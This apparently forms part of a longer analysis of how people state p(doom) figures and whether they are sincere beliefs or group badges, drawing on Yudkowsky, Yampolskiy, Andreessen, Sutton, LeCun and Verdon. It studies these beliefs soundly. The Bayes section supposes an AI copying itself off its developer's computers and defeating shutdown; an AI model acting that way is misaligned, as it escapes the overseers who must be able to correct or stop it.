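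Finally, a speaker may state a number for show without believing it. In a poll before the 2020 American election, 62% of Democrats said they would prefer a giant meteor extinguishing all human life to Trump winning again. Williams thinks, plausibly, that almost none of them meant it. They were telling the pollster how much they disliked Trump. People who say "p(doom) = 100%" after a bad week of news may be doing something similar, and their friends probably understand. But Williams notes that keeping up a pretence takes effort, because the speaker has to remember what she has told people and may feel like a fraud. She can escape the strain by coming to believe what she says, which turns a number stated for show into a shaded one.

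A sincere belief can also be a false badge. Funkhouser observes that a person can sincerely doubt climate change and still be an unreliable Republican. Jonathan Liu's 50% at the demo night was misleading in the same way.

Identity signaling can crowd out two kinds of information. When a speaker states a number for show, listeners learn less about how likely she thinks catastrophe is. When the number is shaded, they still learn exactly how likely she thinks it is, but they learn less about AI, because her belief depends more on her friends and less on the evidence. Shading is a serious problem for a minister who wants to know how dangerous AI is, but not for someone who only wants to know what researchers believe.

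### Why p(doom) makes a convenient badge

A view about AI risk would normally take an hour to explain, but a P(doom) number fits in a profile or a caption. This makes it much easier to meet Funkhouser's conditions that people discuss the belief and display it.

A p(doom) is also hard to check. If someone says there is a 30% chance of rain every day for a year, we can count the wet days and see whether they make up about 30% of the total. Humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would not refute an estimate of 10% or even 50%. Short-term predictions about AI can be checked, but two people may agree about next year's models and still have very different p(doom)s.

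Williams argues that a single voter's mistaken political belief rarely changes a policy, so the social rewards of agreeing with friends can easily outweigh the practical rewards of being right. Most people who state a p(doom) are in the same position, since they lose little by being wrong. The argument is weaker for the head of an AI company or a minister, whose estimate might affect what happens, and for anyone who spends her savings because of her number. All of them have more reason to get it right, although the executive and the minister also have larger audiences to please.

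Numbers are also easy to rank. Two people who say that alignment is "hard" may not know which of them is more worried, but they can tell if one says 80% and the other says 60%. A newcomer can see at once whether her number is high or low for the group, as Levin did. Adjusting it is also easier than changing a yes-or-no belief, because she can move five points without switching sides.

In other ways p(doom) is not a very good badge. Stating a number takes no effort, and a mid-range figure doesn't clearly identify a camp. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, have given similar figures. "E/acc" in a profile name identifies a camp better than any number except an extreme one.

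### An invented example

A small model with invented figures shows how a number could become a better badge and a worse report of belief at the same time. Suppose there are two camps of 600 people each. In camp H, which worries about AI, 200 members believe p(doom) is 10%, 200 believe it is 50%, and 200 believe it is 90%. In camp L, which does not worry, 30 members believe it is 90% and the rest believe it is lower. A share k of camp H says "90%" and the same share of camp L says "zero", whatever they believe. Everyone else says what they believe.

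If k is zero, 200 people in camp H and 30 in camp L say "90%", and all of them believe it. A listener who hears "90%" from a stranger can infer that the odds are 200 to 30, or about 6.7 to 1, that the stranger belongs to H.

Now let k be one half. In camp H, 300 people say "90%" whatever they believe, and 100 of the 300 honest members say it because they believe it. Only 200 of these 400 people believe the number. In camp L, half of the 30 who believe 90% now say "zero", so 15 still say "90%". The odds that a stranger who says "90%" belongs to H rise to 400 to 15, or about 27 to 1, but the chance that an H member who says it believes it falls from 1 to 0.5.

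For any k, a share (1+2k)/3 of camp H says "90%", and each of them believes it with probability 1/(1+2k). In camp L, a share 0.05(1−k) says "90%". Dividing camp H's share by camp L's gives the odds in the table.

| Share k stating the camp's number regardless | Chance that an H member who says "90%" believes it | Average credence of H members who say "90%" | Odds that a speaker of "90%" belongs to H |
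|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 80% | 8.9 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 13 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 27 to 1 |

In the top row nobody is signaling anything, yet the number is already fairly good evidence of the speaker's camp.

Even in the bottom row, hearing an H member say "90%" raises the chance that she believes it from one in three to one in two. Her number carries some information beyond her membership unless k is 1. Some numbers lose less value than others. Nobody in camp H says "10%" for show, so a listener can take a member who says it at her word.

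A number can become a better badge without becoming a worse report of belief. The odds quadrupled because H members overstated their worries and L members hid theirs, each of which doubled the odds. If only the L members had pretended, the odds would have risen to about 13 to 1, and everyone who said "90%" would still have believed it.

Now suppose that shading has led the 300 people in camp H who always say "90%" to believe it, and the 300 in camp L who always say "zero" to believe that. Everybody would say what they said before, so the odds would still be 27 to 1, but every speaker would be sincere. We couldn't distinguish the two situations from public numbers alone.

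The model assumes that people who believe 10% are as willing to say "90%" as people who believe 50%, though most of us find a small exaggeration easier than a large one. It also leaves out skeptics, people who refuse to answer, and people who belong to neither camp, and it makes the camps equal in size. If L were ten times as large as H, the odds that a speaker of "90%" belonged to H would be only 0.67 to 1 with no pretence and 2.7 to 1 with k at one half. And if the listener already knows the speaker's camp, for example because they met at an AI safety club, the number adds no information about camp, and pretence only makes it a poorer guide to belief.

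Most importantly, k is just a number I could set by hand in a spreadsheet, not the result of anyone's choices.

The paper *Explaining costly religious practices* points out that a signaling explanation needs payoffs and people who change their behaviour to improve them. If listeners learned that half of the people who say 90% don't believe it, they might stop being impressed and fewer people might pretend, or the most committed speakers might move up to 99%. Nobody in the model changes camp either, so it cannot show evaporative cooling, in which a group grows more extreme because its moderates leave.

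### Telling them apart

Since the same public numbers could come from sincere, shading or pretending speakers, an investigator needs something to compare them with.

| What to observe | Sincere number | Shaded number | Number for show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's anonymous answer | Matches the public one | Matches the public one | Differs from the public one |
| Choices about money and work | Broadly fit the number | Broadly fit the number | Fit some other number |
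| Good evidence against the camp's view | Moves the number | Moves it less than equally good evidence in favour | Moves it only if the camp's number moves |
| Leaving the camp | Little change | Gradual drift | Quick change |

The simplest way to detect P(doom) numbers that people give only for show is to collect answers anonymously. Experimenters who study political opinions also pay people for accuracy, but that is difficult with P(doom) because nobody can score the answer. Anonymity does not reveal shading, because people who have fooled themselves will give the same number in private.

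Behaviour is harder to fake than a stated belief. In *The evolution of costly displays*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people deciding whom to learn from look for actions that would be a sacrifice for a speaker who did not believe what he said. Williams gives an example of belief without such actions. In 2016 tens of thousands of people endorsed the "pizzagate" theory that senior Democrats were running a trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria. Apparently only one of them called the police or went to look, and most of the others left one-star reviews online.

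But this is weak evidence about any one person. Kevin could sincerely put p(doom) at 60% and still buy a Tesla, since he would see a 40% chance of needing a car for years and may want to enjoy himself in the meantime. People also act against risks they accept, as smokers do when they know that smoking kills. Comparing many people would be more useful, to see whether those with higher numbers save less for retirement, or turn down more jobs at companies they consider dangerous, than people with similar incomes and lower numbers.

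Shading is the hardest to detect, because people who join a group encounter its arguments as well as its social pressures. An oversubscribed AI safety course could ask applicants for their p(doom), choose participants by lottery, and ask everyone again a year later. If the participants' numbers rose more than those of the applicants who weren't chosen, the course would have caused the difference, but it might have done so by teaching them something. To isolate the effect of loyalty, the organisers could give everyone the same arguments and vary only what they say about other participants' opinions. If people told that most of the group was above 50% gave higher anonymous figures than people told that most were below 10%, they would be moving towards the group. Some of that movement could be reasonable, since the opinion of a well-informed group is evidence. Repeating the experiment with strangers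 of equal expertise in place of fellow participants would show how much of the movement depended on belonging.

Williams offers four marks of a belief that works mainly as a signal, none of which he considers decisive alone. The belief is specific to a group, its holders advertise it widely, it is most common among those with the strongest reason to prove their loyalty, and it has surprisingly little connection with the rest of what they think and do. The evidence on P(doom) is mixed. Figures above 90% are specific to a small part of one camp, but 5% or 10% is common among researchers at large. People do advertise their numbers at parties and on podcasts. It is unknown whether newcomers give more extreme numbers than established members, and the evidence about behaviour is anecdotal. The first two marks also fit many sincere beliefs. Physicists, for example, hold many beliefs that few other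 people share, and they publicize them in papers.

Williams admits that people mostly use the signaling hypothesis to dismiss opinions they already reject, and rarely apply it to their own. Tyler and his opponents did much the same to each other in 2010. Someone who wants to examine her own p(doom) could write it down, along with the event, the time period and her reasons, before asking other people for theirs. If her number later moves towards her friends' numbers, she can check whether she has heard a new argument or has only learned what their numbers are.

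## Why does a high number pass for proof of seriousness?

Among people who worry about AI, critics of p(doom) mostly suspect the high numbers of being signals of group membership. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, posted on LessWrong on January 1, 2024, Isaac King wrote that many people had started using a high p(doom) as an in-group signal or a way to open a conversation, and that this was corrupting honest discussion of the probabilities. He was addressing people who want to reduce the risk, and he thought the habit was hurting their cause.

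King labelled the post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. His only example is a tweet that he half remembered and couldn't find again, to the effect that people whose p(doom) is too low can now lose their place in the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". The tweet was presumably a joke. Such a joke works only if readers recognise some real pressure behind it, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure was or how many people felt it.

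He also called the term a shibboleth, but people can pass that test with any number, high or low. A high number is extra proof of seriousness only if insiders think better of someone who says 80% than of an equally well-informed person who says 8%. Most of the evidence people cite for King's claim is about the vocabulary rather than how high the number is.

### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky is one of the fiercest critics of p(doom), yet his own figure is among the highest. He is usually listed at above 95%, and a reporter who met him recalled that he put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. But in a thread on X, which the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he asked people to stop trading these numbers.

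He said he had spent two decades yelling at people at parties to stop swapping made-up "AI timelines", or guesses about when AGI will arrive. Just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom), which he thinks fills the same psychological role. He considers p(doom) a little less absurd than timelines as a "marker of personal identity", but he has five objections to it.

His first point is that a useful figure has to depend on what people do. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of catastrophe is 90% if the laboratories carry on and 85% if they pause, while Beth thinks it is 10% if they carry on and 1% if they pause. Ann's p(doom) is nine times as high, but she expects a pause to remove only five percentage points of risk, while Beth expects it to remove nine. Someone seeking allies in a campaign for a pause might do better to start with Beth.

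Second, people who give the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI works. Third, his own sense of the danger is a rough impression in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. Each step up that scale multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and certainty is infinitely far away. He suspects that forcing intuitions into this form can damage them, and he says he doesn't force his own mind to think that way. Fourth, most people have never had the basic calibration training or prediction-market practice they would need to give the number any meaning.

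The fifth objection is that p(doom) serves as a badge. Yudkowsky thinks that in practice it works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". People should be able to think about the underlying factual questions without pressure and arrive at an overall guess only at the end, which is harder if they already have a number to live up to.

Yudkowsky would gain if people treated high numbers as a mark of wisdom, so his complaint deserves more weight than the same one from an accelerationist. But he gives no examples of the pressure, and his comparison to star signs supports only part of King's claim. Star signs sort people into groups without ranking them. A P(doom) number could likewise show people at a party which group someone belongs to, without a higher number earning that person more respect.

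Other people in the discussion disagreed about where the habit came from. A user called Orthonormal blamed Yudkowsky, whose April Fools' Day essay "Death with Dignity" had described humanity's chances as remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting to improve the odds and never gave an absolute figure. Somebody else remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for p(doom) before the essay came out. Another commenter thought the main cause was anxiety, because frightened people need something to do with their fear, and tribalism is one of several things it leads to. If so, a high number may be mostly a way to say "I'm scared", which friends may meet with sympathy rather than promotion.

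Yudkowsky proposes replacing the p(doom) question by asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters objected that it was unclear whose policy he meant, and that several measures might work together though none would work alone. One defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, since he constantly used such estimates, under different assumptions, to decide what to work on. Another suggested shortening the new question to "What's your min(pol)?" The answer would probably signal identity even better than p(doom), because "a worldwide ban" or "nothing" shows a speaker's position more clearly than "40%" does.

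### What a high number could prove

A group might respect a high number even if nobody set out to reward one. The most obvious reason is that stating it can hurt a person's standing with outsiders. A commenter on King's post thought that most people find a p(doom) weird, off-putting, pretentious and depressing. By Williams's argument about absurd beliefs, a person who accepts that reaction shows that she cares more about the group's opinion than about outsiders'.

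A high number is evidence of seriousness only if stating it damages the speaker's reputation, and a higher number damages it more. Many people in Levin's and Kaste's reports mostly had other AI people around them, so they may have had few people to offend. Outsiders were appalled when Evan Hubinger said "above 10%" in September 2026. If 10% is enough to make a person sound unhinged, saying 90% may do little further damage, and so may be only slightly stronger evidence of seriousness.

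A high number might also show that the speaker has followed the arguments. Most people have never thought about AI catastrophe, so their p(doom) is in effect zero, while someone who says 40% has almost certainly encountered the case for worry. The number is much less useful for comparing two people who have both read the literature. In an Effective Altruism Forum dispute about expert forecasts, one participant similarly argued that learning about the risk raises the estimate of someone who starts near zero, but that once a person knows the basics, learning more may lower it or leave it unchanged. Rohin Shah, for example, accepted many of Yudkowsky's premises but was more hopeful. A newcomer can also repeat "90%" from a podcast without having followed the arguments.

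Selection makes high numbers look more scholarly than they are. If Tyler was right in 2010 that the people most convinced of doom are the most likely to join the group, a visitor would find that its best-informed members had high numbers, even if studying the subject had left as many people unworried as worried.

Finally, a high number seems to imply commitment, because a person who believes that everyone will probably die ought to sacrifice a good deal to prevent it. But as Ann and Beth show, this inference is shaky, since how much a person should do depends on how much she can change. A high figure can even be a reason to give up, as it seemed to be for Jonathan Liu.

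### Roman Yampolskiy's nines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has one of the highest P(doom) figures. On 12 March 2024 he posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X, with a link to PauseAI's list. The technology site TweakTown put the figure in the headline *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* and compared it with Elon Musk's 10–20%. That June, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman told listeners that the engineers he talked to put the risk at 1–20%, but that it was also important to hear from people at 70, 80 or 90%, and from Yampolskiy, at "99.99 and many more nines". Business Insider then reported the interview and gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%.

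Taken literally, these forecasts are very different. At 99.9%, humanity has one chance in a thousand of surviving, and at 99.999999% it has one in a hundred million. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% puts the odds of doom roughly 500,000 times higher than Yudkowsky's 99.5%. Yudkowsky's odds are about two million times those of Yann LeCun, who says less than 0.01%, so the two gaps are about the same size on a log-odds scale. Yet nobody sorts Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky into different camps, so listeners apparently hear both figures as "nearly certain" and ignore the difference.

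Yampolskiy doesn't treat the nines in his estimate as a measurement either. When Fridman asked for the probability over the next hundred years, he replied that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", software that works on the first attempt and never fails afterwards, however much it changes and whoever attacks it. He thinks this is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

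Roman Yampolskiy joked about his P(doom) in an interview for the programme *Digital Disruption*. The host, Geoff Nielson, quoted 99.99% and asked whether he had missed a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines", Yampolskiy said. He explained that he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own, and that logically each of them called for another nine. But an extra nine cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was, so each new person would have to identify a separate danger with a 90% chance of killing everyone. If each danger had a 10% chance, it would take about 22 people to add one nine.

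Nielson then asked Yampolskiy why he didn't say 100%. He replied that one of his proofs might contain a mistake, and that people might have the sense to build only narrow tools, such as a system that only folds proteins. These are good reasons, but they justify far more doubt than his number allows. Very few researchers could claim that their argument has less than one chance in ten thousand of containing a mistake, let alone one in a hundred million. By September 2026, in an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast about the future of civilisation, he was calling the American government's bans on some models "very promising" and noting that laboratory leaders seemed open to pausing.

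In that interview the host, Nate Hagens, said many listeners would already have heard Yampolskiy put the odds of extinction above 99%, and later asked whether he had changed his estimate. Yampolskiy said the figure just expressed the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence. He called it "a general statement" and said the individual nines corresponded to nothing. He also seems to have meant it to apply only if somebody builds superintelligence, although in the earlier interview he had counted the chance that nobody does as part of the remaining probability.

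Yampolskiy's number has become part of his public persona, and interviewers use it to introduce him, but it also stands for a claim, "this can't be done", which he evidently believes and has defended in papers and a book. A listener can't compare it with Hinton's 10–20%, because Yampolskiy is stating a theorem that he thinks he has proved, while Hinton is giving an estimate. Yampolskiy may have another reason to keep the number striking. When Hagens asked him how to avoid spreading fear and paralysis, he said that fear and paralysis among the people developing superintelligence were "what we hope for".

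His case shows that an extreme figure attracts headlines and invitations, but these came from podcasters and journalists, who reward anything surprising. He had also been publishing on the dangers of AI since at least 2012. The attention is therefore weak evidence of whether safety researchers think more of him because of the nines in his estimate.

### Insiders with lower numbers

Many of the most respected people in the field don't have the highest numbers, as they would tend to if insiders awarded status for high ones. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* brought many readers to the subject, says 10%. One list puts the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, at 1–10%, and he gave 10–20% on a podcast. Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, is at about 20%. Even among Yudkowsky's followers, the number isn't a test of loyalty.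 Shapira presents himself as a Yudkowskian in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* while putting doom at 50%. Yudkowsky has long warned about "foom", a self-improving system's sudden leap to superintelligence, but Shapira gives it only a 10% chance.

Some insiders think higher numbers add very little. The head of PauseAI's American branch has argued that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify a pause, and that differences above that level mostly don't affect what anyone should do. She is right if a pause would do little harm. If it would halve the risk and do about 2% as much harm as the catastrophe, it is worth having whenever p(doom) is above 4%. Hendrycks and Ord can then sign the same petition even though their estimates differ by 70 points. But a ban that governments enforce by military strikes might start a war. If that raised the harm to 20% of the catastrophe's,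 the threshold would be 40%, and Hendrycks's estimate would justify the ban while Ord's would not.

She was also unusually frank about her own figure. In 2023 she put the probability of the worst outcomes at 20–40%. It later rose to about 60%, partly because of AI progress and political events, but mainly, she said, because she had felt scared and powerless every day. She suspected the same was happening to others who had lived with the fear for longer. This is a first-hand report of the shading described in the previous section, and it involves no reward.

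She attributed figures above 90% to the politics of the people who built the AI safety movement. Many of them, in her account, are libertarians, who dislike regulation and tend to regard new technology as good. She thinks they need AI to be almost certain doom before they can let themselves restrict it. Someone who had spent several years in the movement outside the Bay Area replied that he didn't recognise this picture, and that people constantly said a risk of 1, 5 or 10% was reason enough to act. He searched for a few minutes for anyone making the libertarian argument and found nobody, though he admitted it was hard to search for. Her one example was an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which he had already cited against her. When he disputed her reading of it, she said she had been going on memory and would take his word for it. Both may have described their own acquaintances accurately.

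Other insiders say people reach a high number by following the arguments. One academic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the case for the difficulty of alignment was far too strong for anyone to rationally put the risk as low as the percent or two that professional forecasters had given it, though he added that the arguments on both sides were far from conclusive. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premises can reach 95% by ordinary inference, and it would be unfair to suspect her of showing off. But her sincerity doesn't answer King, because a group can admire a number that its members sincerely believe.

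People also push their numbers down. Another forum contributor gave probabilities to eleven claims, among them that AGI isn't coming soon and that humanity has a safe way to develop it, and combined them into a p(doom) of about 37.5%. That seemed much too high to him, so he allowed for his biases and for considerations his model had missed, and arrived at 3.38%. His later post gave 17.42%. He may have been right to adjust the 37.5%, but someone trying to impress his friends with a high number would have kept it.

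### Do insiders reward high numbers?

The best evidence of social pressure among insiders involves numbers considered too low. When Destiny began a conversation with Shapira by putting the chance of extinction below 1%, Shapira brought up the 2023 statement on extinction risk "just for some perspective". Shapira has also written that he finds a figure like 0.1% crazy and that people's policy arguments often depend on whether their p(doom) is within the range of sanity. King's lost tweet was also about a number that was "too low". These cases are consistent with a floor, somewhere between 1% and 10%, below which people may have to explain themselves. But that doesn't mean 90% earns more respect than 20%, and Karnofsky had as little sympathy for people above 90% as for people below 10%.

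Some people assume that serious people have high numbers, but others challenge that assumption in public. A developer announced his search tool for AI podcasts on the Effective Altruism Forum with a summary of various people's numbers, and described MacAskill's 10–20% as among the lowest estimates "in serious circles". A reader objected that this implied people with lower numbers weren't serious. The developer agreed that the line was sloppy, and said he had taken it from MacAskill's own description.

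Members can lower their numbers and remain members. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the same forum, announced a drop in P(doom) from 5% to 1%. One reader said it wasn't clear how the reasons added up to such a drop and asked to hear more. Forecasters should ask this about any change, but we would need to know whether a rise from 5% to 25% attracts the same question.

Researchers don't obviously gain financially from giving the highest figures. Even if Tyler was right that people who make their living warning of a danger need it to be real, a researcher who says 10% can justify a salary about as well as one who says 90%. She may have a better case, since donors will want to hear that the work could succeed.

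A high P(doom) does attract attention on shows. Doom Debates (2025) advertised an episode with the question "Who Has the HIGHEST P(Doom)?!", as if it were a contest. A host who wants viewers will naturally favor extreme numbers, and many in his audience watch for the spectacle.

King's claim that people use high numbers as signals is plausible, and Yudkowsky, who knows the scene well, broadly agrees that the numbers serve as markers of identity. But the claim that insiders gain standing by stating higher numbers is so far only an assertion. Some organisations may already have the records needed to check it. A funder whose application form asks for a p(doom) could see whether applicants with higher figures got more money than others with similar experience and equally good proposals. The funder could also hide the answer from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. If applicants who answered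 80% did better than those who answered 8% only when reviewers could see the number, that would show that insiders were rewarding high numbers.

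## What do a zero, a tiny number and a refusal to answer signal?

Low answers to the p(doom) question are harder to interpret than high ones. Someone who says 90% either expects a catastrophe or wants to appear to. Someone who says zero may think that a catastrophe is impossible, that the question is silly, or that the end of humanity would not be so bad. Someone who refuses to answer could belong to any camp. The evidence for what people mean by these answers comes from interviews, essays and posts by a few prominent people, along with some arguments about probability that readers can check, so it doesn't show how many others share their reasons.

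### Zero

The encyclopedia table lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%. In a June 2023 essay, quoted in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, he wrote that "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He argues that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023) reports that he thinks AI is no more likely to come to life than a toaster. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that he believes people control all technology and likens the fear of murderous robots to superstition.

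Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on another venture capital firm's blog, criticises Andreessen for mostly psychoanalysing the people who are worried and saying nothing about the danger itself except that AI isn't alive. That isn't a very good argument. An autopilot holds an aeroplane at 10,000 metres although it isn't alive and doesn't want anything in the way that people do. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that plan well, which need not be alive either. Even if AI could never pursue a goal, a person could still use it to design a biological weapon, which many people would count as doom.

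Andreessen's zero seems to be at least partly a way of mocking the question, and his tone suggests that he isn't really estimating anything. Fortune (2023) reports that he called the worry "ascientific" and hysterical and compared it to the Salem witch trials. Someone who sees the worry that way is unlikely to try to estimate the probability of doom. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* reproduces a post in which Andreessen calls the inner circle of AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift".

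In June 2026, while serving on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Andreessen appeared in *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the episode notes, the think tank promises "more substantive questions", such as who bears the costs of AI and whether institutions can absorb the disruption. The title may have been the think tank's idea, but if serious people have already moved beyond p(doom), Andreessen doesn't need to say zero, and his critics have no number to dispute.

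Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, has sounded equally sure. Truthdig quotes him as putting an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero probability" and calling the stories of doom fictitious. But he may define catastrophe differently from other people. He says e/acc aims to minimise existential risk to "life itself, as a whole", and he thinks future life may be entirely technological. By that standard, it would not be a catastrophe if machines replaced humanity and then flourished. It's unclear whether he had this in mind when he gave his estimate.

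A zero also helps accelerationists argue against regulation. If there is no risk, a safety rule has drawbacks and no benefits. At 1%, an accelerationist has to show that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. According to Truthdig, many accelerationists fall back on the claim that even if AGI is dangerous, free competition would protect us better than governments, because a thousand good AGIs could defeat a bad one. That argument doesn't require the risk to be zero.

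As with numbers in profiles, there is no published evidence that accelerationists use "p(doom) = 0" as a slogan. The people who compile p(doom) lists are at least partly responsible for some famous zeros, as Richard Sutton's case below shows.

### Why a zero can never rise

Taken literally, zero is a strange thing to believe, because no evidence could ever change it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

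new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if doom is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose an AI system copied itself out of its developer's computers and defeated every attempt to shut it down. Suppose also that this was 1,000 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. Someone who had put p(doom) at 0.01% would go from odds of 1 to 9,999 to odds of 1,000 to 9,999, or about 9%. Someone who had put it at zero would stay at zero, because 1,000 times 0 is 0.

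| Starting p(doom) | After one such piece of evidence | After a second, independent piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% |

Most people who say zero are probably rounding down from a very small number. We can check by asking what evidence would raise their estimate to 1%. Someone who is rounding should be able to think of some, while someone who is mocking the question probably won't answer seriously.

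Andreessen could defend a literal zero if the idea of a machine with goals were a contradiction, like a married bachelor. But he would have to be certain of his reasoning. If he allowed a 1% chance that he was mistaken, and in that case accepted the median researcher's 5%, his p(doom) would be 0.05%. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate, a string of nines just short of 100%, has the same problem.

People sometimes treat zero as the default until somebody proves there is a danger. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, objected that one could equally well demand proof that AI is safe. Asking the other side to make its case first may be fair in a debate, but it doesn't justify starting at a probability of zero, because no argument could then raise it.

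### When the end of humanity doesn't count as doom

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, a 2025 copy of the encyclopedia list, puts him at 0%, with a note that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. This zero is a value judgement about extinction, not an estimate of its likelihood. By autumn 2026 he was no longer in the encyclopedia's table.

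In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says it is inevitable that digital intelligence, or humans augmented by technology, will succeed us. He argues that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He calls all four "clear and sure to happen".

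Sutton encourages people to think positively about the rise of designed beings. In his history of the universe, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to these beings. He thinks we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel objected that Nazis were human too, and that we would be right to worry if we knew the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over how the world is run, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad".

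But Sutton also said that succession could turn out badly, that we should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary. Machines that killed everyone would clearly break that last condition, so some AI takeovers would be catastrophes by his own standards, and zero is a poor summary of his view. If doom means that AI takes over from humanity, as many people use the word, his number should be near 100%, minus whatever chance he would give to augmented humans taking over instead. He could appear near the top of the list if an editor recorded how likely he thinks a takeover is, or at the bottom if the editor recorded his opinion of it. The same goes for Rohan Pandey, the e/acc organiser who would call our replacement evolution.

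### Tiny numbers

Yann LeCun puts his P(doom) at less than 0.01% and says AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. The asteroid comparison is a much stronger claim than the number. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century, a hundred times lower than 0.01%. LeCun's two statements are compatible, since one in a million is less than 0.01%. But the strong evidence in the table would raise an estimate of 0.01% to 9%, and an estimate of one in a million to only 0.1%. LeCun probably didn't intend either statement as a careful measurement. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will choose AI's goals and build in safeguards, as they made jet engines safe over decades.

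The software engineer Grady Booch goes much further, with a P(doom) of about 0%. He compares doom to the chance that all the oxygen in his room will move to one corner and suffocate him. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 2.6 × 10²⁶ molecules of oxygen, and each spends about half its time in the left half of the room. The chance of finding them all there at once is a half multiplied by itself 2.6 × 10²⁶ times. That is one in a number with about 80 million billion billion digits, and the chance of finding them all in a small corner is lower still. Evidence 1,000 times likelier if doom is coming than if it isn't would remove three of those digits.

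Booch's number is effectively zero. Physicists can be so confident about oxygen because they have tested the theory of gases thoroughly, and nobody has a theory of advanced AI that is nearly as good. He presumably picked the example because it is absurd. Elsewhere he has argued that people would teach a superintelligence their values, and that worrying about one distracts from the problems computers already cause. The second argument is closer to the AI ethicists' complaint than to a forecast.

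A tiny number can be reasonable. If a preacher announces that the world will end next Tuesday, we should put the chance far below 0.01%. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is a similarly specific story. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon says he asks doomers for the chain of events that leads to our doom and the probability of each link. He says he very often finds a link that is highly unlikely or that physics rules out.

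This question is useful, but it favours low answers because it considers one chain at a time. A chain of five links, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, has a probability of about 3%. If there were ten such chains, all independent, the chance that at least one would be completed is about 27%. In reality, many chains begin with someone building superintelligence and would all fail if nobody did, so the combined probability would be lower than 27%. People with tiny numbers and people with large ones may therefore agree on the probability of every link but disagree about how many chains there are.

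Some small numbers are plainly estimates. Before Destiny gave Shapira his figure of below 1%, he asked what "doom" meant, what period it covered and whether only AI counted. His answer was for human extinction from any cause within a hundred years, and by the end of the conversation he had moved to 5%. He would have had little reason to ask about the period if he only wanted to show which side he was on.

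A low number isn't a reliable guide to a person's politics either. In a LessWrong discussion of e/acc, one user called it the logical position for anyone with a very low p(doom), who would have no reason to wait for the benefits of AI. But people with higher numbers can reach the same position. Another participant, who is "pro-AI" but not part of e/acc, couldn't rule out the bad outcomes, guessed that humanity would survive, and opposed banning technology on principle. In a separate thread, someone pointed out that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that does what we want. Someone replied that accelerationists still mostly have low numbers, which is probably true. These examples come from a forum with few accelerationists, so they are better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are.

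### Refusing to answer

When Fridman asked Verdon for the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans, Verdon answered "I don't have a p(doom)" rather than zero. He called the calculation sloppy because a proper one would have to cover every possible future, and there are astronomically many. He argued that people mostly imagine the frightening ones because evolution made us alert to danger, and that neurotic people do so all day. He also thinks the world is chaotic, so small uncertainties now become large ones later. He said anyone who could estimate such things would be rich from trading stocks.

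Chaos makes only some predictions impossible. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on 4 July 2040, but we can be very confident that July will be warmer than January. The stock market is unusually hard to predict because other traders have already used most of what anyone knows. Anyone who rejects a doomer's 50% because the future is too chaotic to predict can't consistently say that the risk is "near zero".

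Verdon was willing to make other forecasts. He described the most likely future as one in which humans augment themselves with AI. He also said that, in his "Bayesian inference", a few companies and a government gaining control of AI was much more probable than scenarios based on science fiction. His reason was that history is full of people who did terrible things with concentrated power, whereas nobody has seen a machine take over the world. So he does think doom is unlikely, at least compared with tyranny, but he won't put a figure on it.

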